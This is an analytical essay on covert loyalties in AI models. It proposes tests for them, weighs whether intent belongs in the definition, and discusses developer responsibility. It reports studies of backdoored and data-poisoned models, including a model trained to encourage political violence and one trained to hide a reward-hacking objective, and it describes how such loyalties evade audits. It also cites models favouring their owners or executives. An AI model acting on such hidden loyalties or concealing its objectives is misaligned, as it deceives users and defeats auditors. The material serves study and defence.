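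The list may describe symptoms of loyalty, in which case it doesn't conflict with Kwon's conditions. An inflated opinion would then be a symptom that can also have other causes. An experiment that Kwon describes, by Draganov and colleagues (2026), shows how it can occur without loyalty. They prompted one model to love the United Kingdom, collected its answers to general questions, and filtered out every overt reference to the country. A different model trained on the remaining answers still became more favorable to the UK. Nothing in Kwon's description suggests that this second model, though it liked the UK, would look for ways to serve British interests.

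### Sharing someone's aims by coincidence

In the LessWrong post's animal welfare example, a model counts as loyal only if it promotes the cause because the beneficiary wants it. Suppose a donor supports animal shelters and two models steer users toward giving to them. One does so out of concern for animals, the other because the donor wants it. Philosophers mark this distinction with the terms *de re* (about the thing itself) and *de dicto* (about the thing under a description). "Wants" and "concern" are shorthand here for how a model's choices would change in other circumstances.

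A model with a concern for animals and a model loyal to a donor may give identical answers as long as the donor supports animal shelters. If the donor stops supporting shelters and invests in cattle ranches, the first model will keep recommending shelters, while the loyal one will start promoting beef. To find out which model they have, someone must therefore see how it responds when the donor's aims change, or make them appear to change.

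The distinction is clearer than the idea of "interests" it rests on. The post raises the question of whether a loyal model should obey the beneficiary's instructions or promote their values, and whether it should act on their beliefs or its own. People also change, so it is unclear which version of them the model would serve. Kleinig's entry mentions an old form of this problem, in which subjects who were distressed by a corrupt king and wanted to avoid a charge of treason distinguished loyalty to the kingship from loyalty to the king. Similarly, if a board dismisses its chief executive, a model that favored him might keep favoring him or start favoring his successor. Evaluators have to decide what they mean by the beneficiary's interests before they can test whether a model serves them.

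### Four tests

None of the accounts above offers a checklist. The four new tests below combine parts of them, and nobody has yet tried the tests as a set.

An evaluator can use a matched-control test to check whether the behavior singles out one actor. The evaluator replaces the suspected beneficiary with others of similar fame, quality and price, and sees whether the tilt disappears. Fletcher proposed something comparable for people, since he thought a loyal person would refuse when a competitor tried to lure them away.

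The neutrality test checks whether the tilt persists when the model is asked to be impartial. It is a rough substitute for Kleinig's question about cost, because going against an instruction is one of the few costs a model can incur. The test proves little on its own, since a tendency to pick the first item in a list would probably persist too, and a model that conceals its loyalty might comply precisely because someone has asked.

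In the changed-interests test, an evaluator changes the beneficiary's interests and checks whether the AI's behavior changes to match. A slant that comes from liking or habit should fail this test if the evaluator designs the change well.

The breadth test is whether the behavior appears across different kinds of task, as Kwon's third condition requires. Breadth can't be a strict requirement under every definition, because Forethought's includes loyalties that lead to a single fixed action under a narrow trigger. The politician model would do badly on this test even though its makers trained it deliberately.

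A purchasing assistant shows how the changed-interests test works. Suppose the company that trained it sells headset A. Office managers ask the assistant to choose among four headsets with equal prices and test scores, and it picks A 60% of the time, while an even choice would give 25%. The company then sells the A product line to a rival, which puts its own name on it, and the company starts making B, one of the other three headsets. The assistant receives documents reporting the change. Later the company sells B under an unfamiliar brand and licenses its own name for use on A for a flat fee, so extra sales of A earn it nothing.

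| What lies behind the tilt | Maker sells A under its own name | Maker has switched to B, under its own name | Maker's name is on A, its profit is in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit of recommending A | A | A | A |
| Liking for the maker's name | A | B | A |
| Loyalty to the maker | A | B | B |

Switching from A to B reveals the habit but can't show whether it reflects liking or loyalty, because the name and the profit change together. Only the last arrangement separates the name from the profit.

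Evaluators could also vary how much the maker has at stake. Suppose the assistant's tilt toward B is 0, 10 or 20 percentage points above an even choice when the maker earns $0, $20 or $40 on each sale. A line fitted to these results would start at zero and rise half a point per dollar. If the tilt were 15 points at every profit level, the line would be flat, which looks like liking for B whatever the maker earns. In *LoyalLens*, an unreviewed project on small models, 2vane fits a similar line and reports liking without sensitivity to stakes, even in models trained to be loyal.

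A positive slope still needs a control, because the assistant may assume that a profitable product will get better support, which an office manager could reasonably care about. The evaluator should therefore repeat the exercise with a rival's profits. If the slope is the same for the rival, the assistant is responding to profit in general.

### How the measured cases do

The table applies the tests to four of the slants described earlier.

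| Case | Matched controls | Request for neutrality | Changed interests | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preference that follows an assigned identity | Favors whichever maker the prompt implies | Mostly survives | Follows a change of name; a change of interests is untested | Word association, hiring, software and medical advice |
| Software choice in Claude Code | Favors Anthropic; mostly vanishes without the wrapper | Untested, though it withstood invented evidence for a rival | Untested | Choosing suppliers and judges, but not grading code |
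| Bias toward a famous skincare brand | Unclear, since the competing brands were invented | Untested, but a slightly better rating for a competitor ends it | Untested | Shopping only |
| Grok 4 looking up its owner's opinions | Searched for Musk's posts in particular | Occurred despite a prompt asking for all sides; rewording the question ended it in one trial | Would probably follow his opinions, which are not the same as his interests | Contentious questions, and not consistently |

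The changed-interests column is nearly empty because these studies were designed to measure something else. Without that evidence, none of the four cases is established as a loyalty in the strict sense, and the famous brand looks like the weakest candidate.

Self-preference is harder to classify. In Lehr and colleagues' advice tasks, answers favored the option that matched the model's assigned identity 65.6% of the time, and an instruction to be neutral lowered this only to 64.9%. But one false sentence about who made the model could turn the preference toward a competitor. By Fletcher's standard that looks like disloyalty. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because the sentence misinforms the model about who its maker is rather than tempting it away from its maker. A soldier with amnesia might fight for the wrong army without betraying anybody. The preference may be for whichever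 company the system prompt names as the model's maker.

Grok 4's deference to Musk passes the most tests if opinions count as well as interests. If Musk had changed his mind about a war, Grok's answer might well have changed too. But adopting someone's opinions can damage their interests. A chatbot that visibly checks its owner's views before taking a side embarrasses him, so a model loyal to Musk in the strict sense would have had reason not to do it.

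The experiment in *Loyalty Capture* comes nearest to running these tests. The models advised an invented company on spending, such as whether to keep paying $75,000 for a research program. The chief executive would get a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million, and the projection was either just above or just below that. Two sentences in the system prompt determined whether the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. Every version of the prompt told the model to be objective.

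When the bonus was at stake, models reporting to the chief executive recommended cuts that were larger by 8.1% of the budget, compared with 4.3% for models reporting to the auditor. The 3.8-point gap is modest and falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, although the comparison with the board and auditor together meets it. A follow-up with four of the models provides a good matched control, because it kept the reporting line fixed and gave the bonus either to the supervisor or to another executive. The bonus moved the recommendations by 12.2 points when it went to the supervisor and by 4.2 when it went to the other executive.

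The experiment also provides evidence on whether the slant changes when the interests do. The researchers detected no effect for a purchase of equipment that did not affect operating income and so could not affect the bonus. When income was $30,000 short, spending $45,000 instead of $75,000 would secure the bonus. Recommendations near that amount, between $40,000 and $50,000, made up 9.7% of the total when the bonus was at stake and 2.2% when it was safe, though the researchers call this band exploratory.

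The tilt persisted despite a general instruction to be objective, but a sentence that named the bonus as a conflict of interest and said it must not influence the advice reduced the effect from 9.7 points to 1.9. The experiment covered only corporate spending, so the tilt's breadth is unknown, and three of the eight models showed no such effect. Even with those limits, this is better evidence for an unintended loyalty than anything in the table. The beneficiary is again a role, so a new chief executive would presumably receive the same favors.

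So most of the unintended slants measured so far fall short of strict loyalty because of their content, and a definition can exclude them without a condition about intent. But the strict standard also excludes a crude liking for a politician that an attacker deliberately trains into a model, which Forethought would count as a loyalty. Anyone who wants to count the attacker's model but not the headphone assistant has to distinguish them by intent or something else about their origin.

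### Whether a full loyalty could arise by accident

Forethought treats it as an open question whether current methods can deliberately produce a broad loyalty, in which the model chooses when and how to act. If skilled researchers struggle to build one, an accidental one seems unlikely. But an attacker needs loyalty to one chosen person and has little use for most near misses, whereas flawed training can accidentally produce loyalty to anyone. The LessWrong post offers four conjectures about how an accidental loyalty might arise.

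One argument is that loyalty to its creators is a simple goal for a model that knows who made it. If a model learns this before it starts to protect its goals from further training, a simple goal is more likely to be the one that lasts. The evidence covers only the first step. Telling a model who made it changes what it favors, and Pinkowish found that OpenAI's newer models chose OpenAI without being told who made them. Neither result shows the order in which goals form, and both could come from a model merely liking its creator.

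Serving the chief executive may also be a good way to earn reward in training, so that the model learns to do that instead of what the reward was meant to encourage. The post suggests that something like this may have happened with Grok 4, though no public evidence shows that it did. Such a reward could easily come about, as when the sales team rewards an assistant for profitable sales, though that assistant might care about margins and not at all about the company.

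A third conjecture, which has more support, is that models imitate the people and fictional characters in their training text, many of whom are loyal to those who made or raised them. The commenter on Kwon's post noted that the text is also full of advertisers, propagandists and others who push an agenda while trying not to look biased. He cited work by Owain Evans's team, who trained a model on harmless biographical details about Adolf Hitler, such as the name of his dog, and got it to answer as Hitler whenever the prompt asked for a particular format. A little training can therefore call up a whole character that the model already knows. Kwon replied that playing a known character is still a long way from strategic reasoning on someone's behalf. *Loyalty Capture* also fits this conjecture, since its models behaved rather like subordinates who know what the boss would prefer, but it had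 no human group for comparison.

The last conjecture draws on updateless decision theory, which recommends acting on the policy that would have been best to adopt before learning anything about one's situation. A model that reasoned this way might conclude that developers create only models they expect to be glad they created, and adopt a rule such as "don't make your creators regret creating you". The post reports no experiment showing a model doing this. The rule might not even lead to a covert loyalty, because a developer that would be embarrassed by secret favoritism would regret creating a model that practiced it.

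The same reasoning limits unintended strict loyalty in general. The post points out that a model devoted to someone's interests has a reason to avoid whatever that person would condemn. If the headphone company's managers sincerely don't want a biased assistant, an assistant that was loyal to them and knew this would stop pushing their headphones, while one that merely liked the brand would continue.

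## Arguments for and against making intent part of the definition

An attacker who trains a model to have a crude preference for a politician may end up with much the same system as a developer whose model picked up that preference by chance. The main argument for labeling the two systems differently is that only one involves an attacker, while the main argument for a single label is that users know equally little about the preference in both cases.

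### What an attacker changes

The LessWrong post that sorts hidden motives by origin and content supplies most of the material for an intent condition. Set out as an argument, it runs:

1. An attacker, unlike a training process, can adapt to the tests that auditors use.
2. Penalties can deter an attacker.
3. An attacker has to get past the developer's controls, which leaves records.
4. The attacker, or whoever the attacker works for, is ready to use the model.
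5. Cases that call for different defenses should have different labels.

Therefore "covert loyalty" should mean only the deliberate kind.

Ordinary training can also hide a slant, which weakens the point about adaptation. If a developer keeps adjusting a model until it passes a test for brand favoritism, the training removes whatever the test picks up and may leave the rest. But this hides the slant only from tests the developer already uses in training. An attacker can prepare for tests that nobody has run yet, and can do so on computers outside the company, so the two cases still differ.

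Deterrence depends on who the attacker is. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a state risks diplomatic consequences and possible sanctions, an insider risks prosecution, and a terrorist risks prosecution or military retaliation. A state that hoped to control a rival's most widely used model might well accept sanctions. A misaligned AI faces retraining, modification or decommissioning, which is roughly how a developer would respond to an unintended slant. Catching a human culprit is still useful even if the threat of punishment deterred nobody because, as Banerjee has argued, a company can remove that person and retrain with more confidence, whereas a flaw that arose from the training process may return in the next model.

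The controls do little against the investor who fills web forums with flattering reviews, since he never touches the developer's systems. They matter more against insiders, especially if a loyalty takes a lot of data to instill. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, a simple backdoor triggered by a fixed phrase took hold after fewer than 1,000 training examples, while the politician model needed a file of about 60,000 conversations. A file that large would be harder to slip in. However, an insider could first weaken the controls. Forethought cites research in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to backdoor a safety filter.

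A log of what went into the training data doesn't record why it went in. A message asking a colleague to make the model favor someone would show a purpose, but a careful attacker would avoid writing one.

A beneficiary who learned of an accidental loyalty and liked it could also support it. But they would start late and without a plan, whereas an attacker may have arranged a password and recruited accomplices before the model's release.

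The weakest step in the argument is the inference that intended and unintended slant need different labels because they need different defenses. Firefighters call a fire a fire before they know whether someone set it, and investigators call it arson later if the evidence supports that. A defender of the intent condition can reply that researchers who plan defenses may define their subject as they like, and that Forethought's agenda is about attackers. That justifies a boundary for a research program, but it doesn't show that an auditor examining a slanted model should use the same one.

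### If every model qualifies

The other main argument for requiring intent is that the label would otherwise be useless:

1. Almost every model favors some actor in some of its answers.
2. Without an intent condition, the label would cover all of these models.
3. A label that covers every model doesn't tell anyone which ones to worry about.

The evidence that slant is widespread is decent but inconclusive. The examples that Srivastav and colleagues collected don't prove it, because some have no beneficiary and the model's outputs varied between runs, so a single slanted answer may be noise. The studies of product favoritism and national viewpoints provide stronger evidence, but they also found some models with no measurable tilt toward their makers.

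Instead of intent, the definition could require the model to respond to changes in the beneficiary's interests. This would also narrow the label, but it would exclude the attacker's crude model.

A label that applies to every model may still be useful. Every model has some bias, and researchers still find the word "bias" helpful because they measure how much. But "loyalty" doesn't sound like a matter of degree. If a newspaper called a chatbot secretly loyal to a company, readers would suspect a plot, even if the chatbot only overrated the company's headphones. This is a good reason to set some threshold for using the word, but intent is an awkward one because it is much harder to measure than the size of a slant.

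### What users and auditors need

The simplest argument against the intent condition starts from the people a slant affects:

1. The label should warn people that a system they rely on favors somebody without telling them.
2. An unintended slant can cost them as much as a deliberate one.
3. What matters to the people whom a label protects should decide when it applies.

Kwon and co-authors might object that their subject is the danger that a powerful actor will misuse a compromised model, and that they were not writing for shoppers. But their definition depends on whether users, operators and other affected parties know about the loyalty, so warning those people must be part of the definition's purpose.

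A more substantial objection is that deliberate loyalties do more harm, because an attacker can choose the moments at which help matters most. The politician model encouraged extreme acts only when a user's views suggested that acting on them would help the politician, and it did so in about 70% of those conversations. There is no reason to expect a slant from web text to concentrate on the most damaging moments, but it may affect far more conversations. Which does more harm on average is an open question, and the answer would not change the harm to a shopper who has already paid too much for poor headphones.

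People also care whether someone wronged them on purpose. A shopper who learns that the company planned the slant will feel cheated, not just unlucky. That is a reason to tell her where the slant came from, if anyone knows, but not to delay warning her until someone finds out.

Auditors provide another argument for a label that ignores origin:

1. They can list the likely beneficiaries in advance.
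2. They can check for favoritism toward each one whatever its origin.
3. A definition should group cases that the same checks can find.

Working through even a short list would take many audits. Kwon acknowledges in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* that checking a suspected trigger takes one input, while checking a suspected loyalty takes tests across many situations. Lamerton and Roger would have auditors run about 20 automated audits on every pairing of a possible beneficiary with a possible activation condition. Banerjee estimates that there are about 25 high-priority beneficiaries, and 500 to 2,000 more if we count everyone with inside access. With 100 conditions, a number invented for illustration, 25 beneficiaries would require 25 × 100 × 20 = 50,000 audits, and 2,000 would require 4 million. Auditors would have to pick the most plausible pairings, as Lamerton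 and Roger recommend.

Unintended slants are probably easier to find this way, because their beneficiaries tend to be prominent and most of the measured ones show up in ordinary questions. But this difference undermines the claim that the same checks find both intended and unintended slants. When auditors knew who the politician was but not what triggered the model's behavior, their five fixed techniques succeeded in at most 17% of attempts on any version of the model. A check that finds an openly biased shopping assistant could miss a planted loyalty to the same company.

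A shared check also needs a comparison with unaltered models. Lamerton and Roger's smallest model produced loyal-looking behavior in 40% of the 20 audits in which the auditing agent knew everything about the loyalty. The same model without the loyalty training did so in 70%. If the prompts are extreme enough, a small model may endorse extreme acts on anyone's behalf.

Intended loyalty and unintended slant would be different conditions even if the same test detected both, just as flu and heatstroke are different illnesses even though both raise a patient's temperature. But a single term for both is still useful when nobody knows whether the slant was intended, as "fever" is to a nurse who doesn't yet know the cause.

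### Whether anyone can observe intent

The argument from observability asks whether an auditor could apply the intent condition at all:

1. Investigators usually have the model and not the plans of the people who made it.
2. A planted loyalty and an accidental one can behave alike.
3. Auditors have little use for a label when they can't tell whether it applies.

Software security has a similar problem with backdoors, and definitions there usually require intent. Thomas and Francillon's 2018 paper *Backdoors* defines a backdoor as an intentional construct that compromises a system's expected security, and sorts suspicious flaws into intentional backdoors, deniable backdoors and accidental vulnerabilities.

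An intentional backdoor contains an explicit path from its trigger to the access it grants. A D-Link router, for example, skipped its login for any browser that identified itself with a certain string. Read backward, the string contains "joel backdoor", which leaves little doubt about intent. A deniable backdoor looks like an ordinary programming mistake, although the circumstances suggest that someone made it on purpose. According to Thomas and Francillon, a purely technical examination can't tell such a flaw from an accidental one.

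All eleven real backdoors in the paper's table are explicit, so the paper holds their makers accountable. Explicit backdoors are also the easiest to recognize, and a successful deniable one may never be included in such a table, so the table is weak evidence that intent is usually visible.

The claim that planted and accidental loyalties look alike is strongest for loyalties in a model's weights. Nobody writes weights by hand, so a loyalty there is closer to a deniable backdoor, whereas a system prompt instruction to recommend one brand is explicit.

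#### What records can add

People who dispute the claim that investigators lack evidence usually point to the developer's records. Thomas and Francillon recommend searching a program's change history to find when a flaw was added and by whom. Investigators can then ask whether there was a legitimate reason for the change. For a model, the equivalent records are data logs, saved versions of the weights and the change history of the training code.

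A 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and co-authors shows how much such material can help. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, a form of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring used for training), and to conceal it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing what it was hiding, and three found the objective. The LessWrong post attributes their success to finding the training data that had implanted it. Accounts differ on how well direct questioning worked. Lamerton and Roger say it never succeeded under realistic conditions, while Forethought calls the results mixed.

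The experiment is good evidence that access to training data can reveal a hidden objective and where it came from, but weaker evidence that such access can reveal intent. The auditors could recognize the relevant data because the researchers had made it to instill the objective. At the headphone company, auditors would find a lot of marketing text whether somebody had planted it or a web crawler had collected it. The hidden objective also had no beneficiary, so it is only partly comparable to a loyalty.

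Lamerton and Roger's results support the same conclusion. They had a language model rate how concerning 100 random training conversations were from each of several mixtures. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, 7 conversations got the highest rating, and 5 of those were poisoned. A sample that size should contain about 12 poisoned conversations, so the highest rating caught fewer than half, although one is enough to prompt a closer look. The content of these conversations was itself incriminating, since it showed an assistant encouraging political violence. Other poisoned data can look harmless. In the experiment that made a model fonder of the United Kingdom, even a judge who knew exactly how the attack worked couldn't filter the data well enough to stop it.

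Investigators without the training data can sometimes recover hints of it from the model. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. One behavior was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and another was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. When an investigating AI used a tool that made a model with the second behavior write the *user's* messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. This led the investigator to the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the training method.

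Most searches were less successful. With ordinary chat alone, the investigator named the hidden behavior in 35.5% of runs, even with ten guesses. The best tool raised this to 58%. On the models hardest to audit, the average across tools was 22.2%. Sheshadri and colleagues planted every behavior themselves, so these figures measure how often an auditor finds a planted trait, not whether the auditor could tell it from an accidental one. They add that traits that emerge more diffusely may be harder to find.

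Comparing models from different companies can also help distinguish a planted loyalty from an unintended slant. Banerjee expects that a loyalty planted in one company's model will usually be missing from its rivals' models, because an attacker is unlikely to get into all of them. The preference for a famous skincare brand appeared in models from three companies, which suggests that it came from shared web text. But a slant found in only one model could still come from that company's ordinary training, and an attacker who floods the web with text could influence every company's models.

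#### Features that point to a plan

A further objection is that some loyalties would be very unlikely to arise by accident, even if intended and accidental loyalties can look alike. The LessWrong post describes loyalty to someone as close to the most incriminating trait an AI could have, but expresses doubt that this alone would justify significant penalties for that person. Loyalty to an obscure beneficiary, such as a junior engineer, would be stronger evidence of intent, and so would signs of stealth. A culprit might explain the stealth by claiming that transcripts from a disloyal test model, built for research, leaked into the real training data. According to the post, that explanation would probably fail under scrutiny.

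Lamerton and Roger's work suggests why stealth is a useful clue to intent. They taught the politician model when to act and when not to, using conversations in which a user lacked the relevant views or favored a different politician. The medium-sized version wrongly activated in 1.5% of test conversations without the right condition, and in none about another politician. A version trained without these counterexamples wrongly activated in 22% and 19%, though the second figure may be nearer 13% because the AI judge overcounted. Limiting the loyalty precisely took extra training, which may seldom happen by accident. An attacker in a hurry might also skip that training, so a loyalty with imprecise limits is not evidence that it was unintended.

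A narrow hidden trigger is evidence that a covert loyalty was planted, but an accident can still be more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of models with a covert loyalty have a planted one, and that such a trigger appears in 60% of planted cases and 3% of accidental ones. Of 10,000 such models, 200 are planted cases and 9,800 are accidental, so the trigger appears in 120 planted cases and 294 accidental ones. An investigator who finds a trigger should therefore put the chance of a plant at 120 / (120 + 294), or about 29%. An accident remains more likely, even though the trigger is 20 times as common among planted loyalties, because there are 49 accidental loyalties for every planted one.

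Now suppose the beneficiary is also obscure, and that this is 10 times as common among planted cases as among accidental ones, say 50% against 5%. This factor of 10 is called a likelihood ratio. Of the 120 planted models with a trigger, 60 also have an obscure beneficiary, compared with about 15 of the 294 accidental ones, so the chance of a plant rises to about 80%. Multiplying the starting odds by both likelihood ratios gives the same result, since 2/98 × 20 × 10 is about 4, or odds of four to one.

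| Assumed share of planted loyalties | After finding a narrow trigger | After also finding the obscure beneficiary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 4% | 29% |
| 2% | 29% | 80% |
| 10% | 69% | 96% |

Multiplying the likelihood ratios works only if the clues are independent within each group, meaning that a model with one clue is no more likely to have the other. Many signs of stealth would not be independent. If a model has a narrow trigger and also denies having a loyalty, the same training may have produced both. If the second clue then has a likelihood ratio of only 2, the chance that the loyalty was planted is about 45% instead of 80%.

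The numbers here are invented, and they can't yet be replaced with measured ones because nobody has a good collection of accidental loyalties to count. The result depends heavily on how often accidental loyalties have narrow triggers. If the rate were 1% instead of 3%, finding a trigger would by itself raise the chance that the loyalty was planted to 55%. Attackers could also learn which clues investigators use. An attacker who made a model openly fond of a famous beneficiary, with no trigger, would leave little to find. That favors chief executives, who are already prominent in the training data.

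How well intent can be established depends on the case. An investigator who has good records and is examining a strange enough loyalty can be fairly confident about whether it was intended. In ordinary cases, such as when a model overrates its maker or repeats a government's phrases, the question will usually remain undecided.

A label that depends on intent can be useful even when intent is hard to prove. Courts apply such labels all the time and accept some uncertainty, but they can compel people to testify and hand over documents, and an outside auditor usually can't. Security researchers require intent for a "backdoor" but also use "vulnerability" for flaws whose origin they can't prove or don't care about, and a company can fix a vulnerability without settling who caused it. If covert loyalty requires intent, a similar term is needed for slant that is unintended or whose origin is unknown.

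### Not looking, later use and cover

An intent condition may also change how developers and attackers behave. For developers, the worry runs:

1. A slant gets the label only if someone intended it.
2. A developer that never tests for slant has no results to explain and no documents discussing them.
3. A developer that wants to avoid the label therefore has a reason not to test.

A company that deliberately planted a loyalty intended it whether or not it later tested for it, though a lack of testing can make that intent harder for outsiders to prove. A definition could also count recklessness, but the wording "intentionally caused" leaves that out. Requiring intent may give companies a reason not to test, although avoiding tests is risky because customers and journalists run their own. It is still odd for a safety definition to give a careful company more to explain than a careless one. How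 much blame the careless company deserves is a separate question from whether the label applies.

A loyalty that nobody planned can also become useful to someone later:

1. A developer may leave an unintended loyalty in place because it doesn't know about it.
2. Someone who discovers it can exploit it.
3. From then on, it can be as dangerous as a planted one.

Developers keep training their models, which might remove the loyalty by chance, but the loyalty may also pass to the next model if that model is trained on the same data. Exploiting the loyalty isn't trivial, because whoever discovers it has to learn when the model will help and how far it will go. The beneficiary is well placed to find out, though, since he can ask the model for things. A reader of the LessWrong post suggested a related case in which a chief executive might strike a deal with a scheming model, which would then work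 for him for a while without any built-in loyalty to him.

A supporter of the intent condition will say that an unintended loyalty becomes deliberate once someone exploits it. But that person did not cause the loyalty. Under "intentionally caused", a model does not count as secretly loyal if a chief executive discovers that it serves him and quietly keeps it that way. Adding "or deliberately kept" would cover this case, and it would make the definition depend partly on what people do after they find out about the loyalty.

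The remaining argument concerns cover:

1. The more common accidental loyalties are, the easier it is to pass off a planted one as an accident.
2. A definition that ignores accidents gives people less reason to find and record them.
3. Attackers therefore benefit from such a definition.

In the table's invented example, if planted loyalties make up 0.2% of the total instead of 2%, the same two clues leave only a 29% chance of a plant. This is a reason to separate planted loyalties from accidental ones rather than merge the two, but investigators can do that only if they know what accidents normally look like, which means somebody has to collect them. People could collect them under another name, such as "slant", so the cover argument supports a duty to record accidents more than it supports any particular word.

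### Two middle positions

One compromise is to use a neutral label and state the origin beside it. An auditor would report a "covert loyalty" of deliberate, unintended or unknown origin, with the evidence for that judgment. People already describe fires in much the same way. Forethought does something similar, despite its own definition, when it says the Grok 4 case illustrates undisclosed favoritism "whether deliberate or not".

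A similar dispute concerns the term "positive backdoor", which some researchers use for hidden triggers that protect a privately owned model, for instance against theft. *Position*, a paper whose subtitle calls on the field to retire the term, proposes "Secret Alignment" instead. The new name still covers the hidden triggers but does not call them positive.

The strongest objection to a two-part label is that people will drop the second part. "Covert loyalty, origin unknown" will become "secretly loyal" in a headline, and a developer that made an honest mistake will look like a conspirator. The second part may also add little, since the origin will be unknown in most cases, at least to outsiders. A standard form for audit reports would help with the first problem, and auditors could reserve "slant" for favoritism that doesn't respond to the beneficiary's interests, but neither would stop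 journalists from shortening the phrase. The two-part label still seems worth using, because otherwise an auditor who finds strong, undisclosed favoritism could not call it a covert loyalty until she proved that somebody intended it.

The other compromise keeps intent in the definition but reverses the burden of proof. Investigators would presume intent, and the developer could rebut this with evidence such as data logs, test results and a plausible account of where the slant came from. This would give the developer, which holds most of the records, a reason to keep them and to test its models. *Position* takes the same approach to security, arguing that people should presume protection based on hidden triggers is insecure unless rigorous, standardized evaluation supports the claim of security.

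That parallel is limited because a developer can test whether a protection works but can't show that nobody wanted a slant. The headphone company could open all its files and still not prove that no investor planted reviews on the web. A small firm that adapts another company's model has no records of the original training.

The most damaging objection to presuming intent is that the presumption would usually be false. In the invented example, it would be wrong for 98 out of 100 covert loyalties, and for about 71 out of 100 even after investigators had found a narrow trigger. Investigators could limit the presumption to loyalties with several independent signs of design, and accept evidence of reasonable care as a rebuttal. The presumption would then not apply to the headphone assistant, which has no trigger and whose beneficiary appears often in the training text. But it would also not apply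 to a planted loyalty to a famous chief executive if whoever planted it had carefully made it look like ordinary admiration.

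## Responsibility once an unintended slant is known and not corrected

Suppose the headphone company discovers that its shopping assistant overrates the company's own headphones, and leaves it alone because sales are good. The company planted nothing, but many people would say that it is now cheating its customers. Four premises capture the reasoning:

1. The developer knows that its model favors it.
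2. It could remove the slant, or tell users about it, at a tolerable cost.
3. It does neither.
4. Anyone who knowingly keeps an arrangement running for their own benefit answers for it as if they had set it up.

If all four conditions hold, the developer is as responsible for the slant as if it had planted it. This does not settle whether the slant should be called a covert loyalty.

The third premise is mostly a matter of fact, though an incomplete fix, such as xAI's for Grok, can make it unclear whether the premise holds. The other premises need more argument.

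### Keeping a slant and planting one

A landlord buys a flat and discovers after a few months that its electricity meter overcharges the tenant by 5%, and that the surplus goes to him. An electrician wired it badly years ago. The landlord says nothing and keeps sending the bills.

The landlord does the overcharging himself rather than merely allowing it, because he sends a new bill every month. That matters because many philosophers think it is worse to do harm than to allow it. A visitor who notices the faulty meter and walks on only allows the harm. A developer that keeps a slanted model in service is in much the same position as the landlord, since it runs the model and each slanted recommendation goes out under its name.

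A landlord who knowingly leaves a faulty meter uncorrected still differs from one who tampers with a meter. The tamperer set out to cheat, so there is more reason to inspect his other flats. Similarly, someone who plants a loyalty in a model has chosen whom it serves and probably how to hide it. We can require both landlords to repay the overcharge from the day they knew about it and still punish the tamperer more.

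Responsibility for the months before the discovery is harder to settle. "As if they had set it up" seems to make the landlord answer for bills that he sent in good faith. Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, does extend responsibility backwards in this way through ratification, which means approving an act afterwards that one did not order. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the law then treats the act as if the person had authorized it from the start. Ratification can happen without anyone saying so. If a clerk sells a customer an extended warranty without permission, and the shop's owner learns of the sale and keeps the fee, the owner has to honor the warranty.

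To ratify a deal, the owner must know the material facts, and he can't keep the fee while disowning the rest. He can also ratify only what someone did, or claimed to do, on his behalf. An unintended slant fits this last condition badly, because if the assistant absorbed its bias from marketing text, nobody biased it on the company's behalf. Its individual recommendations look more like acts on the company's behalf, but the Restatement's commentary treats computer programs as tools, not agents.

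Ratification fits the case of a rogue employee much better. Suppose an engineer secretly trains the assistant to favor the house brand, hoping to please his managers, and they find out and leave the training in place. The company has then adopted a deliberate loyalty that it never ordered.

The law backdates ratification partly because the customer needs the warranty to have been valid on the day she bought it. Blame can't be backdated, because nobody can knowingly keep something running before they know about it. The fourth premise is more defensible if narrowed to the claim that whoever knowingly keeps such an arrangement running is responsible for what it does from then on, as if they had set it up that day. They should probably also return what they earned from it earlier, but because the money belongs to other people, not because they are to blame.

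The premise also requires that the developer benefit from the slant. A developer that discovers its model repeating a foreign government's scripted phrases usually gains nothing by leaving them in. Doing nothing might harm users just as much, but it would show indifference rather than self-interest, and we would need a different argument to explain why it is wrong. A developer that does gain has a motive to find every fix too expensive, so its excuses deserve closer checking.

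### Who at the company knows

A company can have all the facts that show its assistant is slanted without anyone there knowing that it is. Suppose the assistant favors the house brand of headphones. An engineer sees that the brand comes up more often since the last update and assumes the new headphones are better. An analyst sees revenue rise and credits the holidays. A support agent reads complaints from customers who found a better pair elsewhere. Large AI developers face a harder version of this problem. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that nobody can keep all of a model's behaviors, its training and the consequences in their head.

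It seems fairest to decide whether the company knew by asking whose job it was to put together what the three employees knew. If someone had that job and had the figures, the company can't plead ignorance. If nobody had it, the company is at fault for how it organized its work, and that fault began before the slant did. Adding up what the employees know and attributing the total to the company would mean the company "knew" something that nobody in the building could have told us. Requiring one person to know everything would let companies benefit from keeping their departments apart.

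Holly Smith's 1983 paper "Culpable Ignorance" discusses people who unknowingly do harm because they earlier failed to find something out. Smith calls the earlier failure a "benighting act". In one of her cases, a doctor gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes, because he hasn't read the issue of a medical journal that reported the danger. The doctor is at fault for not reading the journal, but it is less clear whether he is also to blame for the injury, or whether he is no worse than a colleague who skipped the same issue but had no such patient. Smith found it surprisingly hard to justify the extra blame.

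Suppose a product manager at the headphone company cancels a planned test that would detect favoritism in its assistant. The cancellation is the benighting act, and the slanted recommendations that follow are unwitting. If Smith's doubts are right, this manager is no more blameworthy than one who canceled the same test at another company whose assistant turned out to be fair, although only the headphone company has customers to compensate.

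The manager's reason for canceling the test also matters. Alexander Sarch's book *Criminally Ignorant* (2019) is about willful ignorance, in which someone suspects the truth and avoids confirming it, like a courier who deliberately leaves a suitcase unopened. Criminal courts often treat this as equivalent to knowledge. Sarch thinks they should do so only when the person has breached a duty to inform themselves so seriously that they are as culpable as someone who knew. A manager who cancels the test to keep its results out of a lawsuit comes close to meeting that standard, but one who cancels it because it would expose customers' private conversations does not, although she is equally ignorant.

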